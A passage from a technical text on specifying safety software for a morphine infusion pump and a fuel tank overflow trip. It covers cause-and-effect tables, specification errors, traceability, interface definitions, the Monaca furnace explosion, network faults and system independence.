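| Bypass | By key switch, only for testing the sensor and with a supervisor's permit. An alarm sounds throughout, the manual shutdown button keeps working, and the bypass ends by itself after 20 minutes |

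The *Control systems* guidance of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes functions needed at most once a year from those needed more often. Engineers state a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the first kind and a failure rate per hour for the second. In the earlier analysis, the tank's trip is expected to be needed about once in 100 years, so a PFD is the right measure.

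The shutdown takes three minutes because closing a valve abruptly against a long column of moving liquid can burst the pipeline. The level rises only to 7.15 m in that time. The remaining 27 minutes allow for sensor error and give staff a chance to have the pipeline company stop pumping if the valve sticks. Allowing the full 30 minutes means leaving the top 1.5 m of the tank empty.

The entry on sensor faults requires a choice between closing the valve and only sounding an alarm. Closing the valve on every fault interrupts deliveries when a cable breaks. An alarm alone avoids that but leaves the tank unprotected until a technician has repaired the sensor. Neither option helps when a sensor freezes at a believable value. At Buncefield, the gauge on the tank that overflowed had stuck at least 14 times in about three months before the explosion, and operators had begun timing deliveries with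 alarm clocks. The tank's engineers therefore add a requirement for the control system to compare its own level reading with the trip's and sound an alarm when they differ by more than 0.2 m, a difference that a frozen sensor would produce after four minutes of filling.

The 20-minute limit on the bypass also comes from the arithmetic. If a technician switches on the bypass just as the level reaches 7.0 m and everybody forgets about it, the level will be 8.0 m when the bypass ends and 8.15 m when the valve has closed. A bypass with no time limit would have no such margin. At Buncefield, the independent high-level switch was in the wrong position on the night of the accident because the staff did not understand how it worked.

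### Cause-and-effect tables

Engineers then condense the logic into a cause-and-effect table, with causes in the rows and the safety system's actions in the columns. An X in a cell means the cause triggers the action.

| Cause | Close inlet valve | Sound alarm | Hold until manual reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 7.0 m or above | X | X | X |
| Level signal outside valid range for 5 seconds | X | X | X |
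| Manual shutdown button | X | X | X |
| Valve not closed 3 minutes after the command | | X | |
| Bypass on | | X | |

Process engineers, operators and programmers can all read such a table, which is its main advantage over program code. The programmer implements it row by row. The tester triggers each cause and checks every column, including the empty cells, because a bypass that closed the valve would also be an error.

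The table handles combinations of causes less well. When the bypass is on and the level is at 7.0 m, its rows contradict each other, so the engineers have to add a note that the bypass suppresses the first two causes but not the button. Five causes that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and a larger plant has far too many to list.

The tank has one safe state whatever the plant is doing, but in a batch reactor, which makes one load of product at a time through a fixed series of steps, the safe response to a fault may differ from step to step. Margetts (1987) proposed using a PLC to select the shutdown route according to the process conditions, but warned that nobody can test every combination of inputs and outputs at every step of the program. Each step in effect needs its own cause-and-effect table, and a missing table can go unnoticed.

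### A correct program for the wrong specification

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who collected accident cases and wrote *Some Human Problems With Computer Control* (1982), reported the best-known accident of this type. A computer controlled a batch reactor, adding the catalyst that started the reaction and regulating the cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. The managers had told the programmers that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm.

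A computer controlling a reactor received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and held all its outputs constant, as specified. But it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. While the operators were investigating the gearbox, the reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

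No component had failed, and a tester who compared the program with its specification would have passed it. Neither side noticed that the instruction was ambiguous. The managers presumably wanted the reactor kept at a constant temperature, but the programmers kept the outputs steady, which held the flow of water constant. The plant had been through a hazard study, but the study team did not examine what the computer would do.

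*Computer Control and Human Error*, a 1995 book by Kletz and colleagues, lists treating the computer as a "black box" as one cause of incidents at computer-controlled plants. It describes several versions of a computer HAZOP, or Chazop, in which the team examines the control system the same way it examines the pipes. For this reactor, the useful question at each step of the batch would have been what happens if an alarm comes in.

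Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the commands a controller can give. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* uses a reactor of the same kind, in which the hazard is that catalyst is present while the condenser is not working. The analyst examines four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For Kletz's reactor, they lead to requirements such as these:

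| Unsafe command | In the reactor | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary command not given | No cooling water after the catalyst has gone in | Water must flow whenever the reactor contains catalyst |
| Unsafe command given | The computer adds catalyst while no water is flowing | The catalyst valve stays shut until a flow meter confirms the water flow |
| Command given too early or too late | The computer opens the water valve after the catalyst valve | The water valve opens first |
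| Command stopped too soon or continued too long | An alarm freezes the water at its starting flow | No alarm may interrupt the increase in cooling |

The fourth requirement would have prevented the accident, but the first three would not, because some water was flowing before the catalyst went in. An analyst has to consider how much cooling the reaction needs as well as whether there is any, and the method still depends on someone who knows the chemistry.

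The pump's specification could contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose it had set the hard limit as a volume, 10 ml an hour, because the hospital's morphine bags all contain 1 mg per millilitre. The check would pass every test. But if the pharmacy later switched to bags of 10 mg per millilitre, the pump would accept 10 ml an hour, which is 100 mg of morphine an hour. PUMP-112 avoids this by calculating the dose from the concentration, though the result is correct only if the nurse or the hospital's computer supplies the right concentration.

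Ordinary reliability engineering does not catch such mistakes. *Engineering a Safer World* defines a failure as a departure from specified behaviour, so a component that meets a bad specification has not failed. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that losses in which every component works as designed are growing in number and importance.

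### How common specification errors are

The most widely quoted figures on why control systems fail come from HSE's booklet *Out of control* (2003), which assigns a primary cause to each of 34 incidents. The percentages below are taken from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
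| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

HSE said that about 60% of the failures were built in before the system started to operate. Specification and design together account for 59%, and installation brings the total to 65%.

Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, 15 cases would be compatible with a true share of about 29% to 61%. The sample was not random, because HSE wanted cases that straightforward precautions would have prevented, so incidents that were hard to prevent are likely to be missing. The analysis dates from the first edition of 1995. HSE revised the references and some of the guidance for 2003 but left the analysis unchanged, saying that its findings remained valid. The study covers control systems in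 general, so it does not show how often software requirements in particular were the cause.

Choosing one primary cause for an incident is a judgement. Leveson considers the choice of a root cause arbitrary, since an investigator can always go one step further back. One investigator might attribute the incident at Kletz's reactor to the specification, another to the hazard study that left out the computer. A different team could have classified the same 34 incidents differently.

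The study makes a plausible case that specification errors are common enough to deserve as much attention as programming errors. But its 44% figure is weak evidence of the proportion in today's plants, and weaker still for medical devices, which it did not cover.

### Traceability

A large product may have hundreds of hazards and thousands of requirements, so nobody can keep the connections in their head. Traceability means recording them. For the two requirements above, the links would be:

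| | Pump | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Morphine overdose | Overflow of flammable liquid |
| Requirement | PUMP-112 | TANK-01 |
| Design element | Dose-limit check | Trip logic in the safety PLC |
| Code | Function that compares the dose rate with the limit | Program block that compares the level with 7.0 m |
| Test | Enter 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 20 mg an hour | Simulate a rising level and time the valve |

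Following the links from hazards to tests can reveal a hazard that has no test, and following them backwards can reveal code that no requirement calls for. The links also show which tests to repeat when a requirement changes.

Many teams keep the links in a spreadsheet or a dedicated requirements tool and have to enter most of them by hand. Ruiz et al. (2023), in *Why don't we trace*, note that this takes considerable effort and the links often go out of date quickly.

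*Introducing Traceability in GitHub for Medical Software Development* (Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2021) describes a prototype that collects the links between requirements, code and tests during normal programming work. It uses GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss changes. Each user need, system requirement and software requirement is a numbered entry with a label and a line naming its parent. When developers propose a code change, they cite the requirement it fulfils and tag each new test with the requirement's number. A script then updates the parent entries and lists the tests under the requirement. The reviewer who approves the change checks the code, tests and links together. The script can keep the links complete, but the reviewer must still judge whether a test tagged with a requirement really tests it.

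In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the traceability information in ten submissions to the FDA. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for reviewers to assess the products' safety promptly.

Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015) describe the problems in more detail in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, a report on a research seminar. All the manufacturers had attempted traceability, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole paths, such as those from hazards to the requirements that control them. Others had individual links missing or duplicated. Some links were at the wrong level of detail, such as a requirement that points to an entire test report, which the reviewer then has to search for the relevant step. A later analysis of seven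 projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries found similar problems.

Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common each problem is, and a missing link does not prove the device is dangerous. The manufacturer may have controlled the hazard and tested the control without recording the connection, but the reviewer cannot tell that case from one in which nobody did the work.

In the same seminar report, Jane Cleland-Huang, a software engineering researcher, puts part of the blame on the regulators. Manufacturers often add the links at the end, purely for compliance, but regulators also demand links between almost every pair of document types, with little explanation of what each is for. The five types in the table above would need ten sets of links, although four would be enough to reconstruct the rest: hazard to requirement, requirement to design, design to code, and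 requirement to test. Manufacturers deliver some of the links, reviewers accept them, and the next manufacturer concludes that a partial set is enough. Cleland-Huang suggests concentrating on the links between hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims. Reviewers need the links whether or not experiments show that they help programmers.

### One specification for auditors, another for developers

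Links are useful only if they lead to documents that developers use, and IEC 62304 may make that less likely. It lists about a dozen types of content for software requirements, including functions and performance, inputs and outputs, interfaces with other systems, alarms, security, databases and regulatory requirements.

The Johner Institute considers this list badly constructed. Its categories overlap, since an interface with another system is also an input or output. Database requirements usually describe a technical solution and so belong in the architecture. Regulatory requirements come from outside, and developers should first translate them into product features. A requirement such as "the software shall comply with the Medical Device Regulation" is too vague to implement or test.

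Many manufacturers nevertheless use the list as their table of contents. According to the institute, the resulting specification can meet every point of the standard and still be useless for development. For this reason, it says, even some large corporations write two specifications, "one for the auditors and one for the developers". The institute bases this on its consulting work and gives no figures, so it is unclear how many firms do it.

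Keeping separate versions of the requirements for auditors and developers duplicates work and can also hide errors, because the trace links run through the auditors' version while the programmers build from the other. If the developers' version said 10 ml an hour and the auditors' version said 10 mg an hour, every link could be in place and the pump would still have the wrong limit. IEC 62304 does not require the document to follow the structure of its list, so a manufacturer can organise the requirements by function, as in PUMP-112, and use the list at the end to check for omissions.

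## Specifying the connections to people, instruments and other systems

PUMP-112 compares a dose rate with a limit, and TANK-01 compares a level with 7.0 m. Each works only if the number it receives from a nurse, a sensor or another computer is correct.

Interfaces need requirements of their own because two products can each meet their specification and still fail together. The sensor maker tests the sensor and the programmer tests the program, but a mismatch between them may be nobody's job. IEC 62304 requires a plan for integrating the parts of class B and C software, including bought-in ones, and the people who carry out that plan need a written description of each connection to check against. For the two examples, it could start like this:

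| | Rate that a nurse enters on the pump | Level signal to the tank's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.1 to 999 ml an hour | 0 to 10 m |
| Units | mg or ml an hour, always shown beside the number | Metres above the tank floor |
| Timing | The screen responds within 0.5 seconds | A new value every second |
| Error behaviour | The software refuses an impossible entry and explains why | An invalid signal for 5 seconds closes the valve |
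| Identity | Which patient, drug and bag | Which tank, and which of its two level sensors |
| Authority | A nurse may change the rate, but only pharmacists may change a hard limit | Only a technician with a supervisor's permit may bypass the sensor |

### Nurses and the pump's screen

The central term in IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, is "use error", an action or omission by the user that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The term applies whether the person or the design was at fault, but it does not include deliberate misuse.

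In *Assessing Support for Industry Standards in Reference Medical Software Architectures*, Han, Sinha and Lowe (2020) counted 54 quality requirements in the 2015 edition and assigned 41 of them to the user interface. They sorted the requirements by judgement, but the result fits the way the standard works. The manufacturer first describes the users and their surroundings. The pump's users are nurses on day and night shifts, some wearing gloves, often with several alarms sounding at once. The manufacturer then lists the situations in which a use error, such as entering 20 instead of 2, could injure someone, and writes requirements for the screen and keys that make those errors less likely. Small groups of nurses try early versions, and a final test of the finished design has to show that people can use it safely.

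Many of these requirements concern how numbers are displayed. The doctor in the earlier example prescribed 2.0 mg an hour, which a reader who misses the decimal point will see as 20. The pump should therefore display 2 rather than 2.0, and 0.8 rather than .8. If the hospital's prescription system follows the same rule, the nurse won't have to type a decimal point for this dose.

The standard also requires the test plan to state whether participants receive training and the minimum time between training and test, because a nurse who learned the pump's menus ten minutes ago will do better than one who learned them last month. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, which is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If one nurse in 20 makes a certain error, the chance that none of 15 nurses makes it during the test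 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Manufacturers therefore ask participants about hesitations and near misses as well as counting errors.

### Operators' screens and alarms

IEC 61511 includes the operator in the design, analysis and validation of safety systems. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) distinguishes planned actions, such as pressing a shutdown button, from interventions, in which an operator reacts to an alarm or a deviation. The distinction matters for layers of protection analysis because the same operator can start an accident with a wrong action or stop one with a timely intervention.

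The ISA-101 standard covers screens and calls for structured displays, methods of avoiding errors and task analyses. In a task analysis, designers list the steps of a job and the information the operator needs at each one.

Under the alarm standard ISA-18.2, an alarm has to require a timely response from the operator, so a message that nobody needs to act on belongs in a log. For each alarm, a team records the cause, the consequence, the correct response and the time available. For the tank, suppose the operator needs ten minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and act, and the valve needs three more to close. The level rises by up to 0.65 m in those 13 minutes, so the alarm has to sound at 6.35 m or lower for the operator to stop the flow before the trip does.

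The operator also needs time to respond to an alarm. ISA-18.2 treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator and about 12 as the most one can manage. More than ten in ten minutes count as an alarm flood. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists alarm flood and liquid overflow prevention among its safety issues. An operator may never see the tank's alarm during an alarm flood, and the PFD of 0.1 that the engineers assumed for the response would then be far too optimistic.

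### The Monaca furnace explosion

In June 2025 an engineer at Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, used a safety system screen to open the wrong valve, and six minutes later a furnace exploded. The CSB published its final report on 16 September 2026.

The plant heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene, a raw material for plastics. The hot gas then flows to a quench tower. A carbon residue called coke collects in a trap on the way, and Shell had not cleaned any of the seven traps since the plant opened in 2022. To clean the trap at Furnace 5, the company closed two motor-operated valves, one behind the other, between the furnace and the tower. With both shut, gas from the other furnaces could not flow back.

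Workers finished the cleaning on 3 June, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). The next day a process control engineer was supposed to open the valve on the tower side. The engineer had never done this before and had to do it through the logic screen of the safety instrumented system.

*Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a summary of the CSB report, describes a screen showing three valves whose numbers, 511, 512 and 513, differed only in the last digit. The furnace-side valve was near the top and the tower-side valve near the bottom. When the engineer switched to debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top. The engineer then sent the command to the furnace-side valve, and no confirmation step followed.

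An alarm then indicated that a valve was moving. Its text was almost identical to the alarm text for the correct valve, and the operators, who were expecting a valve to open, only acknowledged it. The engineer later opened the intended valve as well. Gas flowed back from the tower into the furnace's firebox, where pilot flames were burning. About 641 pounds (290 kg) had built up when it ignited, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026).

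The explosion broke through a wall of the firebox. Fifteen employees had to leave the area, and rescuers freed a contractor from a lift beside the furnace. Nobody was injured. Shell put the property damage at 95 million dollars, and the furnace was out of service for about seven months.

Shell's own analysis had identified backflow as a potentially fatal explosion risk, and the company had 11 safeguards in place. All 11 were administrative controls, which work only if people know the company's rules and follow them, according to *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026). *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell’s ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026) reports the CSB's finding that employees had not received adequate training and "lacked awareness of" the safety protocols for the job. Controls that all depend on the same knowledge can fail together, just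 as two alarms on one sensor can. Shell's earlier risk analysis had relied on two safeguards in particular, a response to a high-methane alarm and a startup procedure. On the day of the blast, the alarm was suppressed and the staff were not using that procedure.

Selas Linde, which licensed the furnace technology to Shell, had provided a key system that forces staff to open the valves in the right order and a function that closes the furnace-side valve when conditions indicate backflow. Shell used neither for a furnace with both valves shut. Its hazard team had judged further engineering controls "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction".

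Shell had also carried out the operation 19 times without an accident, which is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even with a 10% chance of an explosion on each attempt, 19 successes in a row would happen about one time in seven (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135).

The CSB blamed both the screen and the reliance on administrative controls, and the latter looks more important. A confirmation box would probably not have stopped an engineer who believed they had chosen the right valve. Labels such as "furnace side" and "tower side" would have helped more, but a tired engineer can misread a label too. An interlock that prevents one valve from opening while the other is open works even when the engineer chooses the wrong valve. Shell has since added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if somebody has opened the furnace-side valve by mistake. Operators now move the valves from a local panel, so no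 engineer has to override the safety system.

In *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026), the CSB recommends an engineered control against backflow in every mode of operation and names the guidance parts of IEC 61511 as a model. It also asks Shell to look for other hazards in the unit that only administrative controls address, and to add engineered controls where those hazards could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

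Yenkin-Majestic's resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, had relied on a screen in a similar way. In April 2021 an operator there added solvent to a kettle while its agitator was off. AIHA (2023) reports the CSB's finding that no engineered control prevented this and that the company had relied on indicators on a computer panel. Even if the indicators were accurate, they could not stop anyone from adding solvent. When the agitator started, the solvent vaporised, and vapour leaked out and exploded. One employee died and eight other workers were injured (CSB, 2023).

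### Instruments

The tank's level transmitter sends the PLC an electric current that rises linearly with the level, from 4 milliamperes (mA) at the bottom of the range to 20 mA at the top. Because the scale starts at 4 mA and not at 0, the PLC can tell a cut cable, which carries no current, from an empty tank.

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, refined this in its recommendation NE 43. It reserves currents beyond both ends of the scale for faults. For a transmitter with a range of 0 to 10 m, the bands are:

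| Current | Meaning under NE 43 | Level if the PLC ignored the bands |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mA or less | Fault | −0.25 m or lower |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | Measurement | −0.13 to 10.3 m |
| 21.0 mA or more | Fault | 10.6 m or higher |

The narrow gaps between the bands keep a signal near the edge from switching back and forth between "measurement" and "fault". The specification has to define how the PLC handles a signal in a gap, and treating it as a fault is the cautious choice for a trip.

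The transmitter and the PLC also have to agree on whether a low or a high current signals a transmitter fault, since technicians can usually set the transmitter to do either. If the current goes high, a PLC that ignores the fault bands treats the signal as a very full tank and closes the valve anyway. If it goes low, and the PLC's input converts everything below 4 mA to 0 m, the PLC treats the tank as empty and the trip does nothing while the tank fills. TANK-01's rule about an invalid signal protects the tank only if the input passes on currents below 4 mA.

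Some mistakes stay inside the valid band. Suppose the transmitter covers 0 to 10 m, but someone has set the PLC to expect 0 to 8 m, perhaps by copying the program for a smaller tank. The transmitter sends:

current = 4 + 16 × (true level ÷ 10)

The PLC converts the current back with its own range:

calculated level = 8 × (current − 4) ÷ 16 = 0.8 × true level

| True level | Current | Level the PLC calculates |
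|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | 12.0 mA | 4.0 m |
| 7.0 m (intended trip point) | 15.2 mA | 5.6 m |
| 8.5 m (overflow) | 17.6 mA | 6.8 m |
| 8.75 m | 18.0 mA | 7.0 m |

The trip would act at a true level of 8.75 m, but the liquid overflows at 8.5 m, so the trip can never act. Its calculated PFD is still 0.005, although it fails every time. The transmitter is accurate, the program correctly compares the level with 7.0 m, and 17.6 mA is a valid signal.

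A common type of test would also miss the error. A technician disconnects the transmitter, feeds a test current into the PLC and checks that the valve closes. To simulate 7.0 m, the technician calculates 18 mA from the range in the PLC, and the trip works as it should. The technician would find the mistake by raising the real liquid level, or by making the transmitter itself simulate 7.0 m, because it would then send 15.2 mA.

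The alarm sounds when the level readings of the control system and the trip differ by more than 0.2 m, which gives the engineers another chance to notice that the trip has the wrong range. The wrong range makes the trip's reading a fifth too low, so the alarm sounds once the tank holds more than 1 m. This works only if the control system has the right range. If one engineer set up both systems from the same wrong list, both readings are too low by the same amount and the alarm does not sound.

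The simplest remedy is a single entry that both sides use, such as "4 mA = 0 m and 20 mA = 10 m, measured from the tank floor". Many transmitters can also send their settings digitally over the same two wires using the HART protocol, so software can compare the two ranges automatically.

The pump also depends on a part it cannot measure directly. If it moves fluid by squeezing flexible tubing, the volume per turn of the motor depends on the tubing's inner cross-section, which grows with the square of the inner diameter. Tubing with a 10% larger inner diameter delivers 21% more drug, even when the motor turns at the right speed. The manufacturer therefore has to specify which tubing sets fit the pump, with what tolerance, and what happens if a nurse inserts a different set.

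### Other software

A hospital may connect the pump to its electronic record system, so that the nurse does not have to type the prescription again. The requirement could read:

| Part | PUMP-140: prescription from the record system |
|---|---|
| Range | The hard limit in PUMP-112 applies to imported rates too |
| Units | mg an hour for morphine. The software rejects any other unit and does not convert it |
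| Timing | The software rejects a message that is more than 10 minutes old |
| Repeated message | The software accepts each order number only once |
| Lost connection | A running infusion continues, the screen shows that the connection is down, and the nurse can enter rates by hand |
| Identity | Patient, drug and concentration must match the wristband and bag that the nurse has scanned |
| Authority | The message only fills in the screen. The nurse checks the values and presses start |

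Several rows cover ordinary network events and human actions that happen at the wrong moment. If the record system gets no acknowledgement, it may send the same prescription again. The nurse may have stopped the infusion in the meantime because the patient was getting drowsy, so the pump must not treat the repeat as a new order. The ten-minute rule works only if the two clocks agree, so the specification has to name the time zone and the permitted difference between the clocks. Otherwise the pump could reject every prescription after the clocks change in spring.

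The connection removes typing errors, but it also passes a doctor's mistake directly to the bedside. The nurse used to read the order and type it in, but now only confirms it, and people check less carefully when the numbers are already filled in.

The two companies don't have to invent the message format if they use a standard. For medical images, the standard is DICOM. A manufacturer that claims to follow it has to publish a conformance statement, which lists the functions its product supports, whether the product requests or provides each one, and which image encodings it can handle. A hospital can compare two statements before it buys and see, for example, that a scanner sends only compressed images while the archive accepts only uncompressed ones.

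Many systems use FHIR, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, for records and prescriptions. It defines units of data such as "patient" or "medication request" and leaves most of their fields optional, because hospitals differ so much. A medication request can therefore be valid even if it contains the dose only as free text, which a pump cannot safely interpret. Groups of users write narrower profiles that make certain fields compulsory, so PUMP-140 should name a profile as well as FHIR. The medication request also has an optional field that turns it into an instruction not to give the drug. Under FHIR, a receiver must not ignore this field because it changes the meaning of the rest, and a pump that did ignore it would offer the nurse an infusion the doctor had forbidden.

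The IEEE 11073 standards for bedside devices assign codes to measurements, settings and units, so that a monitoring station can identify the flow rate of a pump from any maker that uses the same codes.

The FDA's non-binding guidance *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) covers devices that exchange information through an electronic interface and use that information. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state the purpose of the interface and who will connect what to it, include the connection in their risk management, and test that the device stays safe when the other side sends wrong data or none. It also recommends that the labelling describe the interface well enough for others to use it correctly. This leaves some of the work to hospitals, whose technicians have to read the description and notice when the connected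 product changes.

Plants use OPC UA to exchange data between equipment from different makers. A value can carry a time stamp, a unit and a status that marks it as good, uncertain or bad, but the receiving program must be written to use them. If a level sensor loses power, the server may go on supplying the last value, 6.2 m, with the status "bad", and a program that reads only the number will show a constant level even if the tank is still filling.

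A module type package is a file that describes the functions, signals and operating screens of a ready-made plant unit, such as one that doses an additive. The company that builds the unit supplies the file, and the plant's control software imports it, which saves engineers from programming each connection by hand. The file mainly describes normal operation, so engineers still have to work out how a shutdown of the dosing unit would affect the reactor next to it.

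### Networks and missing messages

A network can lose, delay, repeat, reorder or misdirect messages. PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety signals over ordinary industrial networks, is designed on the assumption that the underlying network is unreliable, so the two end devices do all the checking. Engineers call this the black-channel approach. The alternative is to build a network that never makes these errors, but that is expensive, and it is hard to prove that the network never makes them.

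| Network fault | How the receiving device notices it |
|---|---|
| Changed data | A checksum does not match |
| Lost, repeated or reordered message | A counter has the wrong value |
| Late message | A timer runs out |
| Message from or to the wrong device | The addresses included in the check do not match |

In any of these cases, the receiver switches to a predefined safe value. If the tank's PLC controlled its inlet valve over PROFIsafe, a cut network cable would close the valve within the time the engineers had set. A shorter time limit protects better but interrupts more deliveries, because a busy network sometimes delays a message by a fraction of a second. The checks work only against accidental faults, so protection against deliberately forged messages has to come from network security.

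Many medical systems cannot fall back on a safe value. A heart-monitoring service has nothing to shut down and can protect the patient only by alerting somebody. In the service that Philips's subsidiaries sell for patients at home, a wearable sensor sends heart recordings to the company, where technicians review the suspicious ones and alert the doctor. In 2024 Philips had to correct the service's software because, between July 2022 and July 2024, it had failed to route some recordings that needed review to the technicians. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and reported 109 injuries and two deaths. Such reports do not prove that a missed alert caused each injury, but delayed treatment of a dangerous heart rhythm can cause injury.

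A doctor who heard nothing could not tell a patient with a healthy rhythm from one whose recordings had been lost. The 4 mA zero solves the same problem for the level sensor, since no current indicates a fault rather than a level of zero. For a chain of software, a useful requirement is that every hour the number of recordings received must equal the total reviewed, waiting and rejected. If 500 arrive and the other three add up to 488, a person has to look for the missing 12. Recordings received must be counted where they enter the company's system, because a count inside the last program would include only those that reached it.

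### What conformance leaves open

Interface standards mainly specify the format of data, and a conformance test usually checks one product against the standard. Neither establishes that two particular products use the same field with the same meaning. DICOM's documentation describes matching conformance statements as a first step, after which the buyer still has to test the two products together.

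Suppose the pump reports "volume delivered: 60 ml". Its developers meant the volume since the pump was last switched on, but the developers of the record system took it to mean the total for the prescription. If a nurse restarted the pump after the first 40 ml, the patient has received 100 ml but the record shows 60 ml. A doctor who relies on the record may then order 40 ml too much, even though both products use the right code and unit.

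"Level" can be just as ambiguous. Some transmitters calculate it from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, which also depends on the liquid's density. Petrol is about three quarters as dense as water, so such a transmitter calibrated with water would report 5.2 m for 7.0 m of petrol. Before the explosion that killed fifteen workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a level transmitter with the wrong density setting showed a falling level in a tower that operators were overfilling.

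For this reason, a good interface specification gives each value a name, a unit and a written definition, such as "height of the liquid surface above the tank floor, for petrol at 15 °C" or "volume delivered since the start of this prescription, including before any restart". It also includes worked examples, which might give a message, the state of the pump before it arrives and what the screen must show afterwards. The developers on each side can try the examples separately, so disagreements appear in the first week, when an email can settle them, rather than in use at the hospital or plant.

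## Choosing the structure, the language and the bought-in parts

After specifying what the software must do and what it connects to, a team decides how to divide the system, which language to use and which parts to buy. These decisions determine how much of the product falls under the strictest rules and how much evidence the team can get from others.

### Separating the trip from the control system

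The tank's analysis multiplied the yearly failures of level control (0.1) by the PFDs of the operator's response (0.1) and the trip (0.005), which is valid only if whatever breaks the level control leaves the trip working. Suppose that one in 100 level control failures has a cause that also disables the trip, such as a mistake that an engineer makes in both programs:

| Route to an overflow | Overflows per year |
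|---|---|
| Level control fails, then the alarm response and the trip fail separately | 0.099 × 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00005 |
| One cause disables level control and the trip, and the alarm response fails | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.00015 |

The tank now overflows three times as often as the company tolerates, although the trip's hardware still meets its target.

Under IEC 61511, a company can build the control system to the same standard as the trip, or make the two independent enough that a control fault cannot stop the trip. Companies usually choose independence, because engineers often adjust the control system and would otherwise need a safety review for each adjustment. HSE treats a control system as safety-related if the company claims it fails less than 0.00001 times an hour, or 0.088 times a year. The 0.1 a year in the tank's analysis is therefore about the lowest failure rate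 a company can claim for an ordinary control system.

Complete separation is rare. Where the two systems share equipment, power, wiring routes or maintenance staff, HSE expects the company to define how it keeps them independent and to consider failures with a common cause. An assessor needs something to check for each shared item:

| Shared item | What could go wrong at the tank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
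| Power supply | A voltage surge damages the inputs of both systems | Drawings that show separate supplies and fuses |
| Network | A faulty control computer floods the network or overwrites the trip point | A list of permitted connections; a test in which the trip works while the control network is overloaded |
| Engineering station, the computer used for programming | An engineer or an intruder changes both programs | A separate computer, or a key switch on the PLC that blocks changes, with a log of its position |
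| Technicians | One person enters the same wrong range twice | A second person's signed check against the transmitter |

A complete loss of power is harmless at the tank because a spring closes the valve. But a reactor that needs emergency cooling depends on power for its protection, so the standby supply is part of the safety system.

The engineering station often gets too little attention. In 2017, attackers reached the safety system's engineering station at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and loaded malware, later named TRISIS or Triton, onto the safety PLCs. A key switch on the PLCs was set to allow program changes. The PLCs detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led staff to discover the intrusion.

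HSE warns that threats can come through maintenance work and software upgrades as well as from the internet. The second edition of IEC 61511 contains security requirements, and Purewal, in an HSE talk to the tank storage industry, called it the regulator's benchmark for safety instrumented systems. For plant security in general, HSE inspectors have used the regulator's own guidance, OG86, since 2017. Two of those inspectors, Evans and Buttrick (2025), presented the change to the international IEC 62443 series in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*. Under that series, engineers group equipment into zones and control the connections between them. Lane (2026) argues in *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* that high-hazard sites must now treat a cyber attack as a major accident hazard. Lane's employer, Capula, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Saudi attack supports the argument.

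### Segregating the parts of a device

The pump manufacturer wants as little code as possible in class C. The segregation that allows this has to protect both memory and processor time. The draft of the new Part 3 of IEC 61508 treats these separately, as spatial and temporal independence.

If the part that exports usage reports runs on the same processor as the motor control, a memory protection unit, a circuit inside the processor, can block it from writing outside its own area. The operating system can reserve 2 of every 10 milliseconds for the motor control. To test the separation, a tester installs a faulty version of the report program that tries to write to the motor control's memory and never finishes its loop, then weighs the delivered fluid to confirm that the flow stays correct. The operating system is then class C, because its failure would break the separation.

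Where the manufacturer divides the software matters more than how well it separates the parts. Screen software is large and changes often, which makes it attractive to move the screen and keypad to a second processor. The screen software still stays in class C unless the nurse can see the true rate somewhere else, for instance on a small display that the motor processor drives. Without that display, if faulty screen software sends 8 mg an hour after the nurse has entered 0.8, and still shows 0.8, the dose check accepts the rate and the nurse cannot see the error.

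The network connection is easier to isolate. If the record system adds a checksum to each prescription and the class C software verifies it, the class C software will reject any message that the network software in between has damaged. PROFIsafe uses the same black-channel approach in plants.

### Limited and full programming languages

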